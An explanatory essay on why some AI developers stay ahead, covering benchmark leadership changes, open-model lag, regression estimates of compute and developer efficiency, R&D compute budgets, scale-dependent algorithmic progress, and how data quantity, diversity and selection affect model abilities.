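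Some later changes of leader were practically ties. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, though each score is uncertain by several points. Epoch counts any increase as a new lead, and notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant differences. GPT-5.5 Pro stays ahead of Fable 5 in the edition that gives Fable 5 a score of 161.0, so the leader in June 2026 depends on when Epoch calculated the scores.

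A company can hold the lead for longer than any one of its models does. In eight of the 17 changes of leader in Epoch's later edition, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI held the record for about 86% of the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Fable 5, and for about 80% of the time that remained after GPT-4 lost first place. Anthropic led for about four months in all, and Google for about six weeks. OpenAI might have led for so long because being ahead helps a company stay ahead, or only because it released new models more often.

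The lead kept changing in late 2026. In early September, GPT-6 Astra tied Fable 5.1 for first place on the Intelligence Index, a broad score published by Artificial Analysis. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the new Astra scored 5 points more than the original but ranked second to Fable 5.2. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had also passed the original Astra, which had fallen from joint first to fifth at best.

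Epoch's trend line predicts a record of about 168 for mid-November, and a November model would have to score above 174 to fall outside the 90% interval. A lead of two or three points could change the order of the companies without departing from the trend.

The overall leader again did not lead in every area. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' tests of robotics and of building interactive 3D scenes, while Fable 5.2 was ahead in factual knowledge and on a set of hard physics problems.

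Competition over price can also move faster than competition over scores. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks from fewer tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two models, matched the original Astra on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task, less than eleven weeks after the original's release. A chart of the highest scores would not show this saving, but it could matter more than a few extra points to a company that runs millions of tasks.

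### How far behind open models are

Some developers publish a model's parameters, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. One way to measure how far these open models lag is to take a new one's score on Epoch's index and find when the first model of any kind reached it. Applied to the scores from Epoch AI, this gives:

| Open model | Release | Score | First model to reach that score | Lag |
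|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

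The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai made these models; Moonshot makes the Kimi series. Kimi K3's lag of about four months is a rough estimate. The 90% interval for its score runs from 154.7, which corresponds to a lag of about seven months, to 159.7, which corresponds to about three.

The lag also changes abruptly whenever a strong open model comes out. Kimi K3 scored 5.3 points more than GLM-5.2, which was 30 days older. At the pace of the overall record, that gain would have taken about four and a half months. A university or company that could use only open models would have seen a jump in July 2026, even though Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind the best closed model.

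## How much of the difference between teams does computing power explain?

The developers of the best closed models generally have far more computing power than the developers of open ones, and that might be enough to explain why they stay ahead. Testing this requires many models with known training compute and scores on the same benchmark. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro. They used regression, which fits one formula to all the models at once, to separate the effect of computing power from the effects of a team's other advantages.

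### Splitting a score into parts

They first corrected each score for guessing, so that a model that knows nothing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. They converted the corrected score y into log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), because each extra point takes more compute near the ends of the scale than in the middle. The fitted formula was

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

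The period effect captures progress that all developers share, such as published improvements in method. The developer effect captures whatever lets one company consistently get higher scores than others from the same compute, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". They estimated it for ten major developers relative to a group of small ones. The model effect is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

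According to this formula, ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. That would take a model from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

To estimate how much each factor contributed, the researchers added the factors to the formula one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged how much each improved the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45% and the model-specific share was 36%.

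Compute was the most important factor the team could identify, but it explained less than half of the differences. Some of the unexplained variation comes from the choice of models. The main source of data was a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it includes many fine-tuned versions of the same model. Just 211 base models account for 770 of the entries. Most versions are listed with their base model's token count, so their recorded compute is nearly the same and cannot explain why some score higher than others.

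The regression also cannot show what effect more compute alone would have on a team's results. Developers tend to give their biggest budgets to methods that did well in smaller tests, and investors prefer companies whose models are already good. Both would make the effect of compute look larger than it is.

### How efficiently each developer uses compute

Compute efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. The regression gives a way to measure it, because a developer effect raises the predicted score just as extra compute would. If M is the factor by which compute would have to grow to have the same effect, then

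0.789 × log₁₀(M) = developer effect

M = 10^(developer effect/0.789)

Microsoft's effect is 1.407. Dividing by 0.789 gives 1.78, and 10^1.78 is about 60, so Microsoft's models scored as if they had 60 times the compute of a small developer's models. DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives a factor of only 2.3. The same calculation for other developers gives:

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Efficiency factor |
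|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are very uncertain. The range within two standard errors of OpenAI's effect runs from a factor of 0.2 to about 600. These companies' models used far more compute than the small developers' models, so a slight change in the slope of 0.789 would greatly change the companies' estimated efficiency.

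Nvidia's factor has a small standard error, but it is affected by undercounted compute. The paper's example of an efficient Nvidia model is Minitron 4B, which scored 18% with 10^21.4 FLOP. Google's Flan-UL2 had needed about 50 times as much compute for nearly the same score. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left. The 10^21.4 FLOP is roughly what the retraining took, and it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A company that already has a large model can produce good small ones with little additional compute, which is a real advantage, but it comes from compute the company used earlier.

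A single benchmark can also mislead, because a developer can train specifically for its kind of question. Microsoft's high factor might come from better data, from learning from a stronger model or from practice on exam-like material, and the regression cannot separate these causes. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with hard mathematics problems and found much larger differences in efficiency between individual models. They suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics.

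The most informative result may be how much models from the same company differ. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. An advantage of that size would raise a score from 50% to 78%. Some of the difference reflects specialisation, since a model built for conversation or code may do badly on exams, and some probably reflects errors in the recorded compute. The random seed probably explains little of it, because the 50 Pythia runs had similar average accuracy at each size. Even so, a company's proprietary methods evidently don't work equally well every time.

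### The claim that compute explains the frontier

Mertens and colleagues report that compute explains 80% to 90% of the performance of frontier models, the best of their time. That figure is a share of a model's score, not of the variation between teams. They took the top-scoring models from the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each model's score among the terms of the formula. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

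Such shares depend on the starting point chosen for compute, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. Comparing the two models directly avoids this problem. Llama 2 scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. According to the paper, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 (10^27.6 FLOP versus 10^23.9), which would by itself have raised the log-odds by 2.9.

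The paper's figure for GPT-4.5, 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is almost certainly too high. OpenAI has never published the number, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.AI, and they acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic. Even if 100,000 of them had run at full speed for 165 days, they would have done 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, about a third of the paper's figure. At a more realistic 35% of full speed, Epoch's ranges give between 1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

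Taking the top of that range cuts the growth in compute from 5,000-fold to about 600-fold. If the rest of the formula stays the same, the change in log-odds divides up like this:

| Source of the change | With the paper's figure | With 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Model | −1.3 | −0.6 |

Compute still explains more of the difference between teams than any other factor. GPT-4.5 also looks less wasteful, because its large negative model effect came partly from a compute estimate that was probably too high.

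The share of improvement that compute explains also depends on the slope. For the larger half of the major developers' models, the paper reports a slope of 0.467 instead of 0.789. With that slope and a 600-fold growth in compute, compute explains about half of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Shared progress among these larger models would be equivalent to about 50 times as much compute, compared with 7.5 times in the full sample. But this group has only 61 models, and the true slope may be steeper because errors in the compute figures tend to flatten a fitted slope.

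Mertens and colleagues did check whether their conclusion holds without the estimates from LifeArchitect.AI. Without them, the top model is DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%. They put its compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 80 times Llama 2's, and conclude that compute remains the main source of progress. Their table contains a mistake, because its four parts add up to 1.2, but the printed total is 2.5 and the two models' scores imply a change of 1.8. The entry for compute, 1.5, does match the formula, and would be about four-fifths of the 1.8 change.

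However, DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and the paper's figure is what the compute formula gives if all 671 billion are counted. Counting only the active parameters gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, only four times Llama 2's compute. At the same slope, that difference explains only 0.5 of the 1.8. The check therefore supports the headline finding much less than it seems to, and DeepSeek's efficiency factor of 2.3 is probably too low for the same reason.

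Estimates of how much of the improvement at the frontier came from compute thus range from about a quarter to more than all of it, depending on the models compared and the compute attributed to them. There is good evidence that compute mattered a great deal, but it doesn't support a figure as precise as 80% to 90%.

### GPT-5, a better model from a smaller run

The paper leaves out reasoning models because it could not measure the compute they use while answering. It reports that with ten of them included, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, although compute remained the most important factor. A prominent exception soon appeared among reasoning models.

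Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was the first main version of GPT to use less training compute than the model before it. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but Epoch considers it very likely. GPT-5 nevertheless outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI moved its effort from pretraining to post-training, the reinforcement learning and other work that follows. Most earlier models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason made extra post-training so valuable that a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the new methods, $20 million for pretraining would have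 been enough, with the same spending on post-training. The tenfold saving is Epoch's rough estimate, and it varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from rivals to release something soon.

GPT-5 was also less unusual than it sounds. According to Epoch, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

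But GPT-5 is a counterexample only if "compute" means the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If experiments are counted, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

A company has a compute surplus when it has more computing power than its planned training run needs. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI suggest that the surplus can be much larger than the amount the run uses. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final runs of models it released.

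That estimate relies on documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter, and on Epoch's calculation of what the final runs cost. The largest uncertainty is GPT-4.5, whose run could have cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion, given Epoch's ranges for its chips, duration and prices. Even $1.2 billion would be only about a quarter of the $5 billion.

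Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of the research and development compute budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to other work, including experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training unreleased models. These are percentages of spending, and the percentages of computation may differ because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a large run.

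Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because they have data on only three companies, with wide margins of error.

Companies differ far more in how much they spend beyond their final training runs than in the share of their budget this spending takes up. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion this way, more than 30 times MiniMax's entire research and development compute budget of $141 million. EleutherAI estimated that 25 training runs with different seeds would cost $10 million, which is 7% of MiniMax's budget and 0.2% of OpenAI's. A company as rich as OpenAI can repeat runs, extend stalled ones, and try ideas that will probably fail, spending amounts that would strain a smaller rival.

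A rough calculation shows why using some compute for experiments can be better than making the final run as large as possible. If the 41-fold spread in efficiency within companies follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of ten randomly chosen training recipes would typically be about nine times as efficient as an average one. A team with 100 units of compute could put all of them into one run with an untested recipe. If it instead used ten units for ten small tests and 90 for a run with the best recipe, that run would be equivalent to more than 800 units with an average recipe.

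This exaggerates the benefit, because much of the spread comes from specialisation and faulty records, which a team can't exploit. If only a quarter of the spread on the logarithmic scale were useful, the final run would be worth about 157 units, still well above 100. This assumes that the recipe that wins the small tests also wins in the large run.

### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

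Small tests can fail to identify the best method if its advantage grows with compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) concluded in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from such methods.

Gundlach and colleagues measure an improvement by how much compute it saves. If a new method needs only a fifth of the compute to match the old one, its gain is 5. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better methods produced a total gain of about 22,000 over those years. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and changed one component at a time. Most changes, such as a different activation function or a different way of marking word order, gave a gain of less than 2.

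The changes also improved performance less in combination than their separate results suggested. The individual gains, including the gain from replacing the older type of network, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. A team that tests its improvements separately and multiplies the results would overestimate the gain in the final run.

The older type was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was the standard language network before the transformer. Its disadvantage grew with scale. In the team's experiments, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach.

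The reason lies in the exponents of the scaling laws. Suppose that the loss above the minimum is aC^(−α) with the old method and bC^(−β) with the new one, where C is compute. If the gain is f, the new method reaches the same loss with compute C/f, so

b(C/f)^(−β) = aC^(−α)

f = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. If, for illustration, α were 0.08 and β were 0.10, the gain would grow as C^0.2, so a method with a gain of 2 at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have a gain of 32 at 10²² FLOP. With the same exponents, a method that doubled the compute needed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would cut the compute needed at 10²² FLOP eightfold, but a team that tested only small models would have rejected it.

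Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and broke down the gain over an LSTM as follows:

| Improvement | Gain at 2023 budgets | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with a transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Balancing parameters and data as Chinchilla did | 3.7 | Yes |
| All the other changes together | 2.6 | No |

Multiplied together, these come to about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the two improvements that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gap might come from data, tokenizers, many smaller innovations or errors in their exponents.

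The figure of 352 comes from a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the paper had 29 million parameters, so a small error in either exponent would greatly change the result. The paper also says that better tuning of the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The measured growth in the advantage, from 7.9 to 29, is therefore much better evidence than the total.

If this is right, developers with large budgets gained far more from new methods than small developers did, even when the methods were public. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements in training methods might have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

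This helps to explain differences between large and small developers, but not between two large ones, since both can use a published method. It also doesn't show that the leading companies now have secret methods with better exponents. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the slope of the relationship between compute and scores during the period they studied. Both improvements that Gundlach and colleagues identified were public before that period began.

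### Competition for compute inside OpenAI

A company with a large surplus of computing power can still leave some of its researchers short. In February 2026, The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* reported the accounts of ten current and former OpenAI employees. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that those working on things other than language models often had their requests turned down, or received too little to test their ideas properly.

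One dispute involved Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. According to people close to him, the company's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the existing approach to language models was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026.

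OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. The two accounts may be compatible, because foundational research can include much work on language models. Neither account shows whether Tworek's idea would have worked. But if the employees are right, a risky idea may get more compute at a smaller company that believes in it than at a larger one that doesn't.

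Compute can also move quickly between projects. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI also reports that experiments per researcher reached a record that month. It links the rise to coding agents, but notes that its available compute had grown too.

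Researchers evidently don't value compute above everything else. In a survey published in November 2026, OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its people. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that researchers would give up colleagues more readily than compute. The survey had only 101 respondents, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the trade was hypothetical.

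Agents need compute as well. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, $2,400 would run 50 GPUs for a full day, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. A team with surplus compute can therefore now use it for some of the research work as well as for experiments.

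### How much compute the leading developers have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers together. It measures capacity by the equivalent number of H100 chips:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
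| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 2.8 times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI. If each developer put the same share of its capacity into its best model, Mertens and colleagues' slope implies that this advantage would raise a 50% score to 59%. OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic would be worth about three percentage points. Both effects are small compared with the 28-point gap between an efficient and an inefficient model from the same company. Differences in total compute therefore do little to explain the order of the leading developers, and Anthropic has held first place on broad indices with less compute than OpenAI.

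By contrast, OpenAI's research and development compute budget was about 35 times that of MiniMax, a smaller company. By the same calculation, that difference would raise a score from 50% to 77%. A small developer would need an exceptionally efficient training recipe to make up for it, and would have less compute to search for one.

Compute advantages can also be short-lived. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a company whose rival has 2.8 times as much compute is about nine months behind. Companies that lack compute can rent it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own.

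## What do larger data sets and learning without labels explain?

Computing power is of little use without enough data to train on. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a larger network does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited text. For a long time, the amount of useful data depended on how much people could label.

### From labelled photographs to raw text

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet contest, labelled by people with 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. The right category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Networks of this general kind dated from the 1980s, but the team combined one with a large labelled data set, fast chips and a method of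 limiting overfitting. Its rivals had the same photographs and could have bought the same cards, so neither the data nor the hardware alone explains why this team won.

Labelling data by hand is slow. At five seconds each, 1.2 million labels take about 1,700 hours. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and labelling those at the same speed would take one person nearly 48,000 years without a break. Predicting the next token avoids this work because the text already contains the right answer.

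A single objective, predicting the next word, can teach many skills. Completing "The capital of Peru is" requires geography, and completing a worked sum requires arithmetic. Any skill that improves some predictions lowers the loss, so training can favour it even if no developer thought of it.

In an early example from 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Józefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. One of the network's 4,096 internal units came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, probably because this helps to predict what comes next. A simple classifier that used the network's units scored 91.8% on a standard test of sentiment, slightly above the previous record. The method helped much less on text unlike reviews.

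GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on about 8 million web pages. Nobody had trained it specifically to summarise, but it wrote rough summaries when users put "TL;DR:" after an article, as people often do online. Its data still reflected human judgement, because OpenAI chose pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. It could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

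By early 2022, Google, DeepMind, AI21 Labs, and Microsoft with Nvidia had all trained large models on unlabeled text. Learning without labels therefore explains a leap by the whole field better than it explains a lasting gap between teams. GPT-3 had more training data than GPT-2 but also over 100 times as many parameters, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from data.

### More text or a larger network?

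The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher comes closer to separating the two. Both models came from DeepMind and used about the same training compute:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-Bench (62 tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
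| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. Its average score in early 2022 exceeded the 63.4% that forecasters had predicted for June 2023. Someone who followed only the growth of training compute would have had no reason to expect this gain.

The formula shows why it was possible. With compute fixed, doubling the number of parameters N means halving the number of tokens D. The loss is lowest when a small shift in either direction no longer helps, which happens when

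α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The fitted exponents α and β are similar, so at the best split of compute between network size and training text, the limits on each add roughly equal amounts to the loss. Gopher was too large for its data, so its developers could have lowered the loss by training a smaller network on more text with the same compute.

Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens for ten times as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both about 3.2 times. They trace part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, but a model measured partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point. This made short runs look worse than they were. Several companies trained on roughly 300 billion tokens,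 in line with the older advice, so they had the same inefficiency.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mixture of the same text sources. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two large runs to compare, and they warn that a larger training set is more likely to include leaked test material. However, *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) used a different collection of text and also found that about 20 tokens per parameter was close to optimal.

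*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that that ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

### Can data make an ability appear suddenly?

More training text can give a network enough examples to learn a rare skill. Suppose one token in a billion calls for a certain skill, and a network needs 1,000 examples to learn it. Gopher's text would contain about 300 examples and Chinchilla's about 1,400, so only Chinchilla would learn the skill.

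The variety of the data can matter as much as the amount. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this with small transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model received inputs x with outputs y = w·x + noise, and had to predict the output for the next input. In the main comparison, every run used 128 million sequences, but the number of different lists varied between runs.

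A model can solve this problem in two ways. It can memorise the training lists and average them, giving each list w_i a weight proportional to

exp(−squared errors of w_i on the examples so far / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the best possible method for the training tasks, but it works badly on a new list. Alternatively, the model can calculate the list from the examples by ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

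w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs so far, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This works for any list, including lists that did not occur in training.

Models trained on up to 64 tasks behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks increased, the models gradually became more like ridge regression, and with about 32,000 tasks they nearly matched it.

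More examples per task made the models better at new tasks if they had trained on more than a threshold number of tasks, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, but worse if they had trained on slightly fewer. The change in behaviour at the threshold would therefore become steeper with more examples per task, and Raventós and colleagues infer that it would be a true jump only if the examples were unlimited.

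Longer training did not make up for a lack of variety in the tasks. In a smaller model, the threshold stayed at roughly 3,000 tasks when the team trained four times as long. With fewer tasks than that, the model first moved towards the general method and then away from it, so further training eventually made it worse at new tasks. In grokking, by contrast, extra training on the same examples leads to the general solution.

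The threshold also depended on the problem and the network. It roughly doubled when the hidden lists doubled in length, and stronger weight decay lowered it but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Nobody knows how to count the separate tasks in ordinary web text, so the experiment can't predict when a language model will cross such a threshold. But it shows that two teams with equal amounts of data could train models with very different abilities.

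The arrangement of the data matters too. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained models on handwritten characters from many alphabets. A model received eight labelled images and had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or look for the same character among the eight. The test used new characters with arbitrary labels, which only the second strategy could handle.

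In-context learning became stronger when characters appeared in clusters, so that the ninth image often matched several of the first eight. It also strengthened as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Both conditions had to hold. Language has both properties. For example, an unusual surname may be absent from most texts but appear twenty times in one story. Copying the name from earlier in the story is then more useful than memorising it.

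Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, failed to learn in context from the same sequences, even with as many parameters as the transformer. Most of the transformers became worse at remembering fixed labels as they became better at using context. Transformers did both well when a character's frequency was roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, which is close to the pattern of words in many languages. The results from Chan and colleagues may help explain why ordinary text suits transformers so well, although their evidence comes from images.

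### The same model with different text

Developers usually remove duplicates and unreadable pages from web text, then use software to score the remaining pages and keep the best. Researchers can measure the effect of this filtering by training the same network on the same number of tokens from different selections.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely used selection of web pages called DCLM-Baseline. A simple classifier picked pages that resemble either answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language or a collection of instructions with responses. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple and elsewhere, compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens each, with and without this filter. Filtering raised the MMLU score from 54.6% to 63.1%, but the average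 over ten tests rose only from 63.3% to 64.8%.

The study's own method, BETR, ranks pages by their similarity to the practice questions of chosen tests and keeps the top tenth of the text. Averaged over the same ten tests, it scored 66.5%. When the researchers aimed the filter at one test at a time, using 140 billion tokens, the same network became a different kind of specialist:

| Test that guided the selection | MMLU | PIQA (everyday physics) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
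|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0% | 74.1% | 25.3% |
| PIQA | 27.0% | 82.6% | 17.3% |
| TriviaQA | 42.2% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| All ten tests | 48.9% | 81.3% | 40.4% |

The model trained on text chosen for PIQA scored close to the 25% that guessing gives on MMLU's exam questions, while the one trained on text chosen for MMLU got more than half of them right. An outsider who knew only the two models' sizes and compute might call the second model's ability emergent or credit it to a secret method.

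The researchers also trained more than 500 models to estimate how much compute good selection saves. Training on text selected by BETR took about 4.7 times less compute than training on unfiltered text to reach the same average score, and 1.8 to 2.8 times less than using the best existing filters. The second comparison matters more for rival companies, because serious developers already filter their data. Given the slope Mertens and colleagues found, that advantage would raise a score from 50% to between 55% and 59%. They count good data sets as part of a developer's "secret sauce", so better data selection could explain some, but far from all, of the efficiency they measured.

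Small experiments can mislead a team about how strictly to filter its training text. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the smaller models did best with only the top 3% of text, but the best share grew with compute, and the trend points to about 30% at 10²³ FLOP. A team that used its small-scale filter in a large run would discard useful variety in the text.

### Preparing for the test

A team that selects text by its effect on test scores may improve the scores more than it improves the model. The version of BETR aimed at the ten tests scored highest on them but averaged 44.2% on 39 other tests, below DCLM-Baseline's 46.3%. Removing text that overlapped with most of the test questions barely changed the scores, so leaked answers were not the cause of the high scores.

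Training on the test task means using knowledge of what a test requires when training a model, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to the training text. This is legitimate, unlike training on the test's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that it accounts for much of the apparent difference between models.

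They compared 56 models that their developers described as only pretrained, using

accuracy = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, c is the point where scores start to rise, and a is the slope. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the set of school-level math problems.

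The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 model families, which had seemed to differ greatly in quality, now followed almost the same curve.

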